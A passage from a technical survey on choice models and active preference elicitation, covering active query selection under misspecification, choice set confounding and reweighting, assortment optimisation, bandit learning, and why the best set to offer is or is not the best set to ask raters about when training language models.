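- Others cared about combinations of features, such as giving more weight to a patient's dependants if the patient was young. Active selection kept its advantage when there were few such combinations and lost accuracy as they multiplied.
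- A third group used features that the learner could not see. The more features were missing, the smaller the gap between active and random selection became.

So a large mismatch mostly removed the benefit of active selection. The simulations used only pairs, so they don't show what happens when near-duplicates appear in the same menu.

Roy and colleagues report a more favourable result. They study prompt routing, which means choosing the language model most likely to give the best answer to each prompt. They estimate the probability $m$ that one model beats another on the current type of prompt and query that pair with probability proportional to $m(1-m)$, so closely matched pairs are queried more often. Each simulated run had 1,000 comparisons, the first 100 of which used pairs chosen uniformly at random.

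In one of their scenarios, no Bradley-Terry scores fit because the preferences for one type of prompt form a cycle. The first model beats the second 53% of the time, the second beats the third 57% of the time, and the third beats the first 65% of the time. Over 100 runs, adaptive sampling still did better than uniform sampling when both used the same estimation method. The choice between two estimation methods made little difference, though it had mattered a lot when the choice model was correct.

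This is good evidence that adaptive sampling can reach a chosen target faster even when the choice model is wrong, but weaker evidence that the target is the right one. Roy and colleagues measure regret against the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores, so a method that finds those scores exactly has no regret, even if they don't rank the models in the order raters would want.

They also replayed real votes, where they could only measure how often the fitted ranking agreed with recorded preferences. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 test questions, adaptive sampling approached 80% agreement after 100 comparisons, while uniform sampling did little better than guessing. Adaptive sampling also did much better on about 33,000 older Chatbot Arena votes. On newer votes between five strong models, from a release of about 140,000 votes, the two methods performed about equally after 300 comparisons, and neither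 was much better than guessing. When all the models seem closely matched, the adaptive rule samples pairs almost uniformly.

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, asked which training queries make a wrong model more accurate. Let $f^*$ be the truth, $\bar f$ the best approximation that the model allows on the test cases, and $\hat f$ the fit from the data so far. The average squared error on the test cases then splits into three parts:

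$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f-f^*)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f-\bar f)^2\big]+2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f-f^*)(\hat f-\bar f)\big].$$

The first part is the error from using the wrong model, which no choice of queries can reduce. The second comes from having limited or unrepresentative data. The third is negative when the other two errors tend to point in opposite directions and so partly cancel.

They also prove an upper limit on the error that includes a penalty for unrepresentative queries. The penalty multiplies the effect of misspecification by the largest ratio of a case's frequency in testing to its frequency in training. If one kind of comparison makes up 60% of the intended use but only 5% of the queries, that ratio is at least 12. The actual error may be much smaller than this worst-case limit.

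Tang and colleagues ran three regression experiments: fitting a line to a curve, locating sources of sound, and predicting how a drug moves through the body. They compared four ways to choose data:

- drawing at random from the test cases,
- maximising expected information, the standard active method,
- maximising information with a penalty for straying from the test cases,
- adding a further term that favours data likely to make the errors cancel.

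The last method was the most accurate in all three experiments, even though its data were the least representative of the test cases in the sound and drug experiments. In the sound experiment, the standard method's error rose slightly as it collected more data, although its data were becoming more representative. Accuracy therefore depends on more than how well the data match the test cases. None of the experiments involved choices between options, so the last method's advantage over random selection might not carry over to raters.

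### When the menu depends on who is choosing

In the example with near-duplicates, every rater is equally likely to see each menu. A different problem arises when some raters are more likely than others to see certain menus. Tomlinson and colleagues call this choice set confounding, and it can make IIA appear to fail even when every person obeys it.

The earlier example with cat people, dog people and a fish shows how this happens. Cat people, a quarter of the population, pick the dog 1/4 of the time, and dog people pick it 3/4 of the time, whether or not the fish is on the menu. But cat people see the menu without the fish 3/4 of the time, compared with 1/4 for dog people.

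| Menu | Cat people among those who saw it | Recorded share for dog | Share if everyone saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, dog | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5/8 |
| Cat, dog, fish | 1/10 | 7/10 | 5/8 |

Different groups of people saw the two menus, so a model that allows for context effects would learn a false effect of the fish. It would still predict new data well as long as the same people kept seeing the same menus, but its predictions would fail once the developer assigned menus differently.

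Tomlinson and colleagues show that the recorded shares match the population's true average if menus don't depend on the chooser or if all choosers have the same preferences. When preferences vary and menus depend on the chooser, people who each obey IIA can produce any pattern of choice shares, so we can't tell from choices alone whether the menu influenced anyone.

Adaptive querying doesn't have to create a connection between a rater's tastes and the menu that rater sees. There is no connection if the rule learns from everyone's pooled answers and the next rater arrives at random. One appears if the rule uses a rater's earlier answers to choose that rater's next menu, as a system that personalises its questions would. It can also appear by accident, for example if a vendor replaces generalist raters with specialists in the same week that the rule moves from pairs to larger menus.

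### Random queries as a way out

The simplest protection is to choose some queries at random. In the example with near-duplicates, suppose the greedy rule keeps choosing menus of four, and the developer picks 10% of queries at random, half of them pairs, so that pairs make up 5% of the data. The fitted gap rises only from −0.69 to −0.64, so the menu of four still looks more informative and the rule keeps choosing it. The rule switches to pairs only if the random share is more than about 25%. At 30%, it eventually switches, and the gap settles at 0.26, with A correctly ahead.

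A random warm-up can have the same effect at lower cost. Starting with equal numbers of pairs and menus of four is enough to move the greedy rule towards pairs, because pairs happen to look more informative at the gap the warm-up produces. With other menus, the rule could just as well move in the wrong direction.

### Reweighting towards a chosen mix

Random queries are more useful if the developer also records the probability with which the rule selected each menu. Let $\pi_t(S)$ be that probability for query $t$, and let $q^{\circ}(S)$ be the mix of menus that the developer wants the fit to reflect. Giving each answer the weight

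$$\frac{q^{\circ}(S)}{\pi_t(S)}$$

makes the fit converge to the best-fitting value for the chosen mix, whatever the rule preferred to ask. This breaks the feedback between scores and queries. It requires every menu in the chosen mix to have some chance of selection each time. A purely greedy rule fails this condition because it gives its favourite a probability of 1 and everything else 0, so it needs the random share to make reweighting possible.

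The weights can make estimates less precise. Suppose 10% of queries are random and the adaptive rule always picks menus of four for the rest, so that each query has a 5% chance of being a pair and a 95% chance of being a menu of four. If the developer wants an equal mix, each pair gets a weight of 10 and each menu of four a weight of 0.53. By the usual rule of thumb for weighted samples, 1,000 such queries give about as much information as 190 unweighted ones.

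Reweighting also can't correct a wrong choice model. In this example, an equal mix gives a gap of −0.11, so the reweighted fit still puts B ahead. The developer gets the right order only by choosing a mix with at least 60% pairs, and can't work out that threshold from the weights. Choosing the mix means deciding which comparisons the reward model should get right.

When menus depend on the rater, the weights should use the probability of the menu given the information about that rater used to assign it. In the pet example, suppose the target is an equal mix of the two menus. Cat people saw the menu without the fish 3/4 of the time, so their choices from it get a weight of $0.5/0.75=2/3$. Dog people saw it 1/4 of the time, so their choices from it get a weight of $0.5/0.25=2$. The weighted group then has one cat person for every three dog people, like the population, and the share choosing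 the dog returns to 5/8.

Tomlinson and colleagues prove that this works if every menu is possible for every kind of person and the recorded characteristics capture everything that links people to menus. The second condition is hard to verify when people assemble their own menus by browsing a shop. A developer whose software assigns the menus is in a much better position, because the software can log the probability of each menu.

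A test of the method used simulated data with 20 items and 10,000 choices. In these data, 25% of menus were random and the rest favoured items the chooser liked. As this favouritism grew, an ordinary logit predicted better on menus assigned in the same way but worse on random menus. Reweighting improved its predictions on random menus. When the favouritism was weak, reweighting slightly reduced the accuracy of a model that allowed for context effects, apparently because the weights added noise.

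They also reweighted hotel bookings on Expedia, estimating the probabilities from details of each customer's search. Reweighting greatly reduced customers' apparent aversion to high prices. If Expedia mostly shows people hotels that already suit them, price is one of the few things left to choose on, so the raw bookings exaggerate how much it matters. Reweighting also shrank the apparent context effects involving price but did not remove them. They had no bookings from randomly chosen lists of hotels to check these corrections against.

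### Correcting the scores after fitting

Roy and colleagues use recorded probabilities differently. They first estimate how often each model beats each other model, without assuming Bradley-Terry holds. Then they find the Bradley-Terry scores closest to those estimates, using weights the analyst sets in advance. These weights don't depend on how often the rule selected each pair, so adaptive sampling cannot change the target scores.

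The last step corrects for errors in the estimated win rates. For a single score gap $\hat g$ with an estimated win rate of $\hat m$, each possible query contributes

$$\hat g+\frac{1}{\hat m(1-\hat m)}\cdot\frac{\mathbf{1}\{\text{asked}\}}{w}\,(Y-\hat m),$$

where $w$ is the probability with which the rule asked about the pair, $\mathbf{1}\{\text{asked}\}$ is 1 if it did and 0 otherwise, and $Y$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The developer averages these contributions. Suppose the estimated win rate is 60% and the true one is 70%. The initial gap is 0.41, and the correction adds $0.1/0.24=0.42$ on average. The result is 0.82, close to the true gap of 0.85.

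Individual corrections can be large. If the rule asks about this pair a quarter of the time, one win adds 6.7 and one loss subtracts 10, so the method needs many answers for the corrections to average out. Roy and colleagues prove that, if the estimated win rates improve quickly enough, the selected model approaches the best one at the fastest possible rate, apart from constants and logarithms. As with reweighting, "best" means the best-fitting scores under the analyst's weights. The method covers only pairs, so a developer who also uses larger menus would have to extend it.

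A developer can also use random queries to check whether any of this is necessary, by fitting the model separately to each kind of menu. If the model is correct, the scores should match apart from noise. In the example with near-duplicates, the fitted gap is 0.41 for pairs and −0.69 for menus of four. With 100 random queries of each kind, the difference between these gaps would be nearly four times its standard error.

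## How do sellers choose which products to offer?

A shop that offers more products makes a sale more often, but its cheap products take some sales from its expensive ones. The assortment problem is to find the set of products that earns the most per customer on average. If $p_i$ is the price of product $i$, the expected revenue from offering the set $S$ is

$$R(S)=\sum_{i\in S}p_i\,P(i\mid S).$$

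These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, because customers can leave without buying. Without that option the problem would be trivial, since the seller could offer only the most expensive product and everyone would have to buy it.

The number of possible sets quickly grows too large for a seller to try them all. For example, a grocer with room for 15 of 300 coffees could fill the shelf in about $8\times10^{24}$ ways (Berbeglia and Joret, 2016, *Assortment optimisation under a general discrete choice model*).

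### A price cutoff is optimal under the logit

Give buying nothing an attractiveness of 1 and product $i$ an attractiveness of $v_i=e^{r_i}$, where $r_i$ is its score. Under the multinomial logit, revenue is then

$$R(S)=\frac{\sum_{i\in S}p_i v_i}{1+\sum_{i\in S}v_i}.$$

Talluri and van Ryzin (2004), in *Revenue Management Under a General Discrete Choice Model of Consumer Behavior*, showed that some set of the highest-priced products is always optimal. For a short proof, let $R^*$ be the best revenue that any set achieves. Every set satisfies $R(S)\le R^*$. Multiplying by the denominator and rearranging gives

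$$\sum_{i\in S}(p_i-R^*)\,v_i\le R^*,$$

with equality only for the best sets. So the best sets are the ones that make the left side as large as possible. Each product adds its own term to that side, and the term doesn't depend on what else is in the set. The seller should therefore include every product with a price above $R^*$ and leave out every product with a price below it. With $n$ products, this leaves at most $n$ sets to compare instead of $2^n-1$.

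Suppose three products cost 10, 6 and 3, and each is as attractive as buying nothing.

| Prices offered | Customers who buy | Revenue per customer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/2 | 5 |
| 10 and 6 | 2/3 | 5.33 |
| 10, 6 and 3 | 3/4 | 4.75 |

The seller should offer the first two. Adding the third brings in more buyers, but it cuts the share of customers who buy each of the first two from 1/3 to 1/4.

The seller can find the best set without knowing $R^*$ in advance by considering products from the highest price to the lowest. Adding product $k$ changes the revenue to a weighted average of the current revenue and $p_k$, so it raises revenue only if $p_k$ is higher than the current revenue. Offering only the product priced at 10 earns 5, adding the one priced at 6 raises revenue to 5.33, and adding the one priced at 3 would lower it. Greater popularity wouldn't make the third product worth adding.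 If it were five times as attractive, adding it would cut revenue to 3.88.

The same reasoning applies when stock is limited. An airline that sells a seat today gives up what the seat might earn later, so it subtracts that amount from every price. If the amount is 3 in this example, the net prices are 7, 3 and 0. The airline should then offer only the first product, which earns 3.5, compared with 3.33 for offering the first two.

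When the number of products is limited, the best set may no longer be the highest-priced products. If the seller can offer only one product, a product with price 10 and attractiveness 0.1 earns 0.91, while one with price 6 and attractiveness 1 earns 3. The problem is still easy to solve, because the seller only has to find the products with the largest values of $(p_i-R^*)v_i$.

### What changes under richer models

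The proof relies on IIA, which keeps each $v_i$ the same in every set. Suppose instead that customers follow a nested logit in which the products at 10 and 6 are in one group. Offering both then earns

$$8\cdot\frac{2^{\tau}}{1+2^{\tau}},$$

where 8 is their average price and $\tau$ is the parameter from the bus example. This is less than 5 when $\tau$ is below about 0.74, so the seller should then offer only the product at 10. The product at 6 no longer belongs in the set, even though its price is higher than the best revenue, because too many of its buyers would have paid 10.

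The best set may leave out one product but include a cheaper one. The 2001 working paper by Talluri and van Ryzin has an example with tickets at \$410, \$110 and \$60. Half the customers consider only the first two and buy the cheapest of these on offer, and the other half can afford only the third. The best set is the \$410 and \$60 tickets, which earn \$235 per customer. If the seller has to offer every ticket at or above some cutoff price, the best set is the \$410 ticket alone, which earns \$205 per customer.

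In another example, an airline has fares of \$800, \$500 and \$450. As seats run short, it should stop selling the \$500 ticket before the \$450 one, because some business travellers who would pay \$800 qualify for the \$500 ticket but not the \$450 one.

Finding the best set is much harder under some choice models than others. In the table, "fast" means the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of products. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve fast.

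| Choice model | Finding the best set |
|---|---|
| Multinomial logit, with or without a size limit | Fast |
| Nested logit, if $\tau<1$ and customers who choose a group always buy from it | Fast |
| Nested logit without one of these conditions | NP-hard |
| Markov chain | Fast |
| Markov chain with a capacity limit | NP-hard, even to get arbitrarily close |
| Mixed logit, even with two types of customer | NP-hard |
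| Ranking-based | NP-hard, even to guarantee any fixed share of the best revenue |

The nested logit results come from Davis, Gallego and Topaloglu's *Assortment optimization under variants of the nested logit model*, and Berbeglia and Joret review most of the others. In the Markov chain model, each customer starts at one product. If it isn't on offer, the customer moves to another product with a fixed probability, and continues until reaching one that is on offer or leaving. Choosing the best set is hard under the mixed logit because each customer type has its own ideal price cutoff, but the seller must offer everyone the same set.

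NP-hardness describes the worst case, and many realistic problems are manageable. *Assortment Optimization under a Single Transition Model* (Nip, Wang and Wang, 2017) examines customers who switch products at most once. If a customer's first choice is missing, the seller recommends some of the products on offer, and the customer buys one or leaves. The seller's problem is NP-hard even if customers can switch from each product to only two others. Still, standard optimisation software solved random cases with 500 products, taking an average of 70 seconds in the slowest setting.

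All these results assume that the seller knows the model's parameters, but richer models are harder to fit. Pham and Mai (2026), in *Globally Optimal Estimation of Nested Logit Models*, found that standard software can stop at a poor fit without warning. In the hardest case, the best of 15 attempts (five restarts of each of three programs) was 4.3% worse than a fit that their method certified as nearly optimal.

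### What a price cutoff still guarantees

A seller can also use a price cutoff even when it isn't optimal. Berbeglia and Joret proved a lower bound on the revenue from this if customers' choices satisfy regularity, with buying nothing counted as an option.

Let the distinct prices be $q_1<\dots<q_k$, and let $N_j$ be the probability that a customer offered the best set pays at least $q_j$. The argument has three steps:

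1. Start with the best set and remove every product cheaper than $q_j$. By regularity, each remaining product sells at least as often as before.
2. Add every other product that costs at least $q_j$. The share of customers who buy nothing cannot rise, so the share who buy something is still at least $N_j$.
3. Every sale now brings in at least $q_j$, so this price-ordered set earns at least $q_jN_j$.

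If $R_{\text{cut}}$ is the revenue from the best price cutoff, it follows that $N_j\le R_{\text{cut}}/q_j$ for every $j$. With $q_0=0$, the best possible revenue is

$$R^*=\sum_{j=1}^{k}(q_j-q_{j-1})N_j\;\le\;R_{\text{cut}}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{q_j-q_{j-1}}{q_j}.$$

The last sum is at most $k$ and at most $1+\ln(q_k/q_1)$. For prices of 10, 6 and 3 it is 1.9, so the best price cutoff earns at least 53% of the best possible revenue. If the highest price is ten times the lowest, the best cutoff earns at least 30%, for any number of products. Berbeglia and Joret constructed cases in which no price cutoff does better than these limits. The hardness results for ranking-based models imply that no fast algorithm can guarantee much more in general.

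Price cutoffs usually do far better than this. Nip and colleagues tested them on random examples of their single-transition model, with 1,000 examples in each of 28 settings. On average, the cutoffs earned between 96% and almost 100% of the best revenue, although in the worst example they earned only 68%. Sometimes a small change to the rule makes it optimal. *Assortment Optimization under the Sequential Multinomial Logit Model* (2017) covers customers who look at one level of products before the next. In one example, a single cutoff earns 89.3% of the best revenue, but separate cutoffs for the two levels are always optimal under this model.

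The seller doesn't need a choice model to use this method. It can offer each of the $k$ price-ordered sets for a while and keep the one that earns the most. The guarantee can fail if customers show decoy effects like those in the hiring experiments, because these effects violate regularity.

### Learning while selling

A seller with new products has to learn how attractive they are from sales, and each experiment with a poor set costs money. Agrawal, Avadhanula and colleagues (2017), in *MNL-Bandit*, study this problem for customers who follow a logit. ("Bandit" is the standard name for problems of learning through repeated choices, after the slot machine.)

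Their method offers the same set until a customer buys nothing, and counts how many times customers bought each product before that. One customer in $1/P(0\mid S)$ buys nothing on average, where 0 stands for no purchase, so the expected count for product $i$ is

$$\frac{P(i\mid S)}{P(0\mid S)}=v_i.$$

This expected count equals the product's attractiveness whatever else was in the set, so the seller can average the counts from different sets. Agrawal and colleagues point out that this is essentially IIA. If IIA fails, the average mixes different quantities. Suppose a product has an expected count of 1 when offered without its near-identical twin. Adding the twin would only split the product's buyers, so the expected count would fall to 0.5, and the estimate would depend on how often the seller offered the two together.

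The method chooses the next set by calculating an upper confidence limit for each $v_i$ and picking the set that would earn the most if each $v_i$ equaled its limit. The seller therefore tends to offer products it knows little about, and uses the resulting sales to correct estimates that are too high.

With $N$ products and $T$ customers, the total revenue the new method loses by not offering the best set from the start grows no faster than about $\sqrt{NT}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. No method can do substantially better in general. An earlier method experimented for a fixed period and then committed to one set. In simulations with 10 products, the earlier method found the best set in 97 of 100 runs when it was clearly ahead, but in only 7 when the gap was small. The new method lost less revenue than the earlier one in every setting except the one with the largest gap.

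The guarantee assumes that customers are at least as likely to buy nothing as to buy any particular product. Agrawal and colleagues consider this realistic for online shops. They also give a version without the assumption, but its guarantee is weaker because the method still gets a new estimate only when someone leaves without buying. A seller offering five products, each 60 times as attractive as buying nothing, must wait for 301 customers on average to get a new estimate.

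### Learning from pairwise wins

Saha and Gaillard (2024), in *Stop Relying on No-Choice and Don’t Repeat the Moves*, avoid this wait with a method called rank-breaking. If a customer buys product $i$, it counts as a win for $i$ over every other product in the set and over buying nothing. Let $w_{ij}$ be the number of wins for $i$ over $j$. Under the logit,

$$\frac{w_{ij}}{w_{ij}+w_{ji}}\;\to\;\frac{v_i}{v_i+v_j}$$

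as the data grow, whichever sets the seller offered. The seller can therefore change the set after every customer.

The simpler version of the method compares each product directly with buying nothing, which works poorly when almost everyone buys. The better version can go through a popular product $j$:

$$v_i=\frac{v_i}{v_j}\times v_j.$$

For each product, this version uses whichever intermediate product gives the lowest upper limit for $v_i$. Saha and Gaillard proved that the lost revenue then no longer grows without limit as fewer customers leave without buying. In simulations with 50 products, sets of five, and customers who rarely left without buying, this version lost much less revenue than both the simpler version and the MNL-bandit method.

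The method no longer needs customers to leave often, but its model still includes the option to leave, and Saha and Gaillard do not settle whether an efficient method could work without that option. Rank-breaking also depends on IIA as much as the MNL-bandit method does, and in the example with two types of rater it would rank the minority's favourite first.

Rank-breaking also works on old sales records. Han, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning an Optimal Assortment Policy under Observational Data*, show that each product in the best set must have been offered often, but not necessarily together with the others. Their method uses lower confidence limits instead of upper ones, because a product with few recorded sales may look attractive by luck, and a seller who cannot experiment can't correct the mistake. If IIA fails, however, records of two products offered separately don't show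 how many sales they would take from each other.

### The cost of optimising under the wrong model

Nip and colleagues measured how much revenue a seller keeps when it chooses the best set of products under one model but customers follow another. They compared their single-transition model, the Markov chain, and a model of "choosy" customers, who consider one alternative if their first choice is missing and leave if that is missing too. The table shows average revenue as a percentage of what the seller could have earned with the correct model, for prices drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In the "many links" cases, customers can move from a product to any other, while in the "few links" cases they can move only to some.

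| Products | Markov customers, seller assumes single transition | Markov customers, seller assumes choosy | Choosy customers, seller assumes single transition | Choosy customers, seller assumes Markov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, many links | 99.4% | 94.1% | 92.3% | 90.9% |
| 50, many links | 99.5% | 78.6% | 57.4% | 51.2% |
| 5, few links | 99.3% | 98.0% | 98.5% | 97.3% |
| 50, few links | 98.3% | 91.7% | 90.8% | 86.3% |

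The loss ranges from under 1% to almost half. With 50 products, many links and more unequal prices, a seller who mistook choosy customers for Markov ones kept only 37% on average, and 9% in the worst example. This is probably because Markov customers keep looking, so a seller who expects them can offer a few expensive products and rely on customers to find those products. Choosy customers mostly leave before they do, so overestimating customers' patience costs the seller more than underestimating it.

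These figures may not match a real seller's losses. The models tested did not include the logit, and the simulated seller knew every parameter and was wrong only about what customers do when their first choice is missing. A real seller would fit the wrong model to sales data. Fitting could reduce the loss, as it did for the seller who assumed linear demand, or increase it, as in the airline's spiral-down.

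A wrong model can also be better than the available alternative. Berbeglia and Joret cite a large field experiment on the shopping platform Alibaba, in which choosing products with a logit model earned more than choosing them with the machine-learning method the platform was using.

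## Is the best set to offer also the best set to ask about?

The best set to offer is also the best set to ask about if one user picks without making mistakes and then receives one recommendation. This result comes from research on recommender systems, which show a user several products and learn from the user's pick. A designer wants each set to contain something the user will like, and also wants the pick to improve the next recommendation. *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2010) proved that a set that is best for the first aim is also best for the second. *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) extended the result, but most of the result's assumptions don't hold for rater queries.

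### The value of a set as an offer and as a question

Let $u(x)$ be the user's utility for product $x$, meaning how much the user values it. The system doesn't know $u$ but has a probability for each function it might be. If the user always picks their favourite, offering the set $S$ is worth

$$\mathrm{EUS}(S)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x\in S}u(x)\Big],$$

the expected utility of selection. Now suppose the pick is only an answer. The system updates its probabilities and recommends the best product from the whole catalogue $X$. The user can then expect

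$$\mathrm{EPU}(S)=\sum_{x\in S}P(x\text{ picked})\,\max_{y\in X}\mathbb{E}\big[u(y)\mid x\text{ picked}\big],$$

the expected posterior utility. The value of information is the difference between this and the expected utility of the best recommendation without asking. Unlike D-optimal design, this measure gives no credit for knowledge that wouldn't change the recommendation.

Here is a simplified version of one of their examples, with four laptops and three equally likely types of user.

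| Laptop | Video editor | Traveller | Generalist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (fastest) | 10 | 1 | 5 | 5.33 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6.00 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 8 | 6.33 |
| D (longest battery life) | 1 | 10 | 6 | 5.67 |

Without asking, the system would recommend C, worth 6.33 on average. The six pairs have these values:

| Pair | Value as an offer | Value as a question |
|---|---|---|
| A, D | 8.67 | 8.67 |
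| A, C | 8.00 | 8.67 |
| B, D | 7.67 | 8.33 |
| C, D | 7.67 | 8.33 |
| A, B | 7.33 | 8.67 |
| B, C | 6.67 | 8.67 |

B and C have the highest averages but make the worst pair to offer. They are still an excellent pair to ask about, because only an editor picks B. The system can then recommend A after an answer of B and D after an answer of C.

### Why the best offer is also a best question

The proof forms a new set $T(S)$ by replacing each product in a set $S$ with the product the system would recommend if the user picked it. For example, if $S$ contains C and D, editors and generalists pick C, and the best recommendation for them is A. Travellers pick D, which is also their best recommendation. So $T(S)$ contains A and D.

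Asking about a set is worth at least as much as offering it, because the system can always recommend the product the user just picked. Offering $T(S)$ is worth at least as much as asking about $S$, because users choose from $T(S)$ themselves instead of having the system assign them a product from it. In the example, a generalist who picked C when asked would be assigned A, worth 5, but would choose D, worth 6, if offered $T(S)$. Letting users choose raises the average from 8.33 to 8.67.

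Now let $S^*$ be the best set to offer. For every other set $S$ of the same size,

$$\mathrm{EPU}(S^*)\ge\mathrm{EUS}(S^*)\ge\mathrm{EUS}(T(S))\ge\mathrm{EPU}(S).$$

So no set is a better question than $S^*$. The converse is false, as B and C show.

### Finding a good question quickly

The theorem also saves computing time. A computer needs only the products in a set to value it as an offer, but it has to search the whole catalogue after each possible pick to value the set as a question. In *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2011), an exact search with 506 products took two weeks to find the best question and two days to find the best offer.

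A greedy search took 0.93 seconds. It starts with the best single product and keeps adding the one that most raises the offer's value. This works well because the value is submodular, meaning that a product adds less to a larger set. A new product helps a user only by the amount it beats their favourite in the set, and that favourite can only improve as the set grows. A copy of a product already in the set adds nothing.

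If a set's value is submodular and never falls as products are added, the greedy set achieves at least $1-(1-1/k)^k$ of the best possible value with $k$ products. This bound is 75% for pairs and never less than 63%. In the laptop example, the greedy search picks C and then A, which achieves 92% of the best possible value as a pair to offer and 100% as a pair to ask about.

### What remains when users make mistakes

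Suppose the user picks each product other than their favourite with the same small probability. The theorem still holds, but only when comparing all sets of up to $k$ products, because a larger set gives the user more chances to pick the wrong product and a smaller one may be better. The greedy guarantee also weakens. A randomised version of the greedy algorithm is guaranteed 37% of the best possible value on average.

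If mistakes follow a logit, the best offer may no longer be a best question. Viappiani and Boutilier proved a limit on the difference. With utility measured in the same units as logit scores, the best offer's value as a question is within

$$\Delta_k=W\!\left(\frac{k-1}{e}\right)$$

of the best question's value, where $W(z)$ is the number that solves $We^W=z$. The limit is 0.28 for pairs and 0.60 for sets of four. For a pair, it equals the largest expected loss from picking the worse product. This happens at a utility gap of 1.28, where the user makes a mistake 22% of the time. Astudillo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *qEUBO*, proved a bound with the same constant for a simpler rule, which chooses the set as if users made no mistakes.

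A limit of 0.28 can be too loose to help. In Viappiani and Boutilier's noisiest example, utilities lie between 0 and 1, so users pick the better of two products at most 73% of the time. The value of information is 0.020 for the best question but only 0.005 for asking about the best offer. Raters who split 60:40 or 70:30 are about this noisy, so a developer who asks them about the best offer could lose most of the benefit of asking while staying well within the limit.

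### Possible utilities without probabilities

A designer who has no basis for assigning probabilities to utility functions can use a minimax-regret method, which keeps a set of possible functions and considers the worst case among them. The regret of an offer is the utility of the user's favourite product in the catalogue minus that of their favourite in the offered set. The designer chooses the offer with the smallest worst-case regret. To evaluate a question, the designer finds the best recommendation after each possible answer and the largest regret that could remain.

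The theorem holds here too, by the same replacement argument. In the laptop example, the best single recommendation has a worst-case regret of 5. Offering A and D reduces it to 2, and the remaining regret arises because a generalist would still prefer C. Asking about A and D also reduces it to 2, and no other pair does better.

This version assumes error-free answers, since one mistake could rule out the user's true utility function. Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, allow for some error. They want to help a housing agency choose between policies for allocating homes to homeless people. Utility is a weighted sum of a policy's features, $u^\top x$. If the user prefers $x$ to $y$ in answer $t$, the method keeps every $u$ for which

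$$u^\top(x-y)\ge-\epsilon_t,\qquad \epsilon_t\ge0,\qquad\sum_t\epsilon_t\le\Gamma.$$

The budget $\Gamma$ limits the total error, so the user can make many small errors or one large one. The designer chooses comparisons to maximise the final recommendation's worst-case utility or minimise its worst-case regret.

In simulations, Vayanos and colleagues scaled guaranteed utility from 0 (no questions) to 1 (full knowledge of the user's utility). Ten comparisons planned in advance achieved 0.78, compared with 0.56 for random ones. When the method chose one comparison at a time, the lowest guarantee among 50 simulated users was 0.91, compared with 0.54 for random comparisons and 0.50 or less for four earlier adaptive methods.

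They also proved that questions cannot improve worst-case utility if the designer can recommend any mixture of the options. Suppose a fair policy is worth $w$ to the user and an efficient one is worth $1-w$, where $w$ could be anything from 0 to 1. An equal mixture guarantees 0.5. A comparison could show that $w$ is at least 0.5, but the guarantee would stay at 0.5 because a user with $w=0.5$ values every mixture at 0.5. Worst-case regret does improve, from 0.5 for the equal mixture before the question to zero for the fair policy afterwards, because the fair policy is then the best choice for every remaining $w$. A language model can produce responses in any proportion, so a developer who judged questions by worst-case utility would see no reason to ask raters anything.

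### One user or a population of raters

The theorem assumes that the person who answers also receives the recommendation. But a developer uses each rater's answers to train a model for everyone, so the equivalence fails.

Suppose half the raters value a short response at 1 and a long one at 0, and the other half have the opposite preference. Everyone also gains 0.2 from the right tone, which is equally likely to be warm or neutral. The developer knows all this except which tone is right, and has to choose one response for everyone. The best menu to offer a random rater has one short response and one long one, and is worth 1.1 to the rater on average. But the rater's pick depends only on length, so the developer learns nothing about tone from it. The best menu to ask about is a pair of short responses that differ in tone, although offering that pair is worth only 0.7 on average.

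*Preference Elicitation For General Random Utility Models* (2013) accordingly uses separate criteria for predicting a group's ranking and for predicting one person's. If the developer were personalising a model for each rater, the one-user theorem would be relevant again.

The method with an error budget also assumes one user. Suppose 60% of $N$ raters prefer $x$ to $y$ and the rest prefer $y$. The method would treat the disagreement as one person's errors, so the utility gap could be at most $\Gamma/(0.4N)$ in favour of $x$ or $\Gamma/(0.6N)$ in favour of $y$. Vayanos and colleagues suggest a budget that grows with the square root of the number of answers, so both limits shrink towards zero as $N$ grows. With enough raters, the method would treat the responses as equally good.

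### A rater who keeps nothing

The equivalence still holds if the user doesn't keep the product they pick. The value of a question then depends only on the later recommendation, so with error-free answers the designer can find a best question by finding the best set to offer.

However, the developer no longer gains anything from making a good offer. Raters don't need to like the responses on a menu, so a menu like B and C is as good as A and D if the developer learns as much from it. When answers are noisy, the developer should look for the best question directly, since they may learn much less from the best offer. The argument also requires that the designer can include any possible recommendation in a question. A developer can't do this if the trained language model will produce responses that weren't available when raters were answering.

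### One question or a whole budget

The theorem covers only the last question before a recommendation. With two questions left, the best offer can be a poor first question. Suppose there are four equally likely users, each with a different favourite laptop worth 10. The first user's favourite is E and the second's is F. F is also worth 1 to the third and fourth users, and all other utilities are close to zero. E and F are then both the best pair to offer and the best single question, worth 5.5 on average. But asking about this pair first leads to an average of at most about 7.75 after two questions. If the first question instead uses two laptops that nobody much wants but that split the users two against two, the second question can identify the user, and the final recommendation is worth 10.

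Choosing one question at a time can still work well over a long series. In simulations with 187 rental flats and sets of three, Viappiani and Boutilier's greedy method found the user's best flat in about 5 rounds with low noise and 12 with high noise. With noisy answers on a housing dataset, it sometimes got stuck on a worse option. Astudillo and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the expected loss from their one-step rule after $n$ queries falls to zero faster than $1/n$.

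These results require an update after every answer, but rater data often arrive in weekly batches. Applying the theorem separately to each query in a batch would select the same menu every time. A single error-free user would then give the same answer every time, so queries after the first would add no information.

### When the answer model is wrong

The equivalence doesn't depend on IIA. If answers are error-free, a probability distribution over utility functions is a ranking-based choice model, which can represent near-duplicates correctly. The model in which each mistake has a constant probability also violates IIA, and the theorem still holds for it with sets of up to $k$ products.

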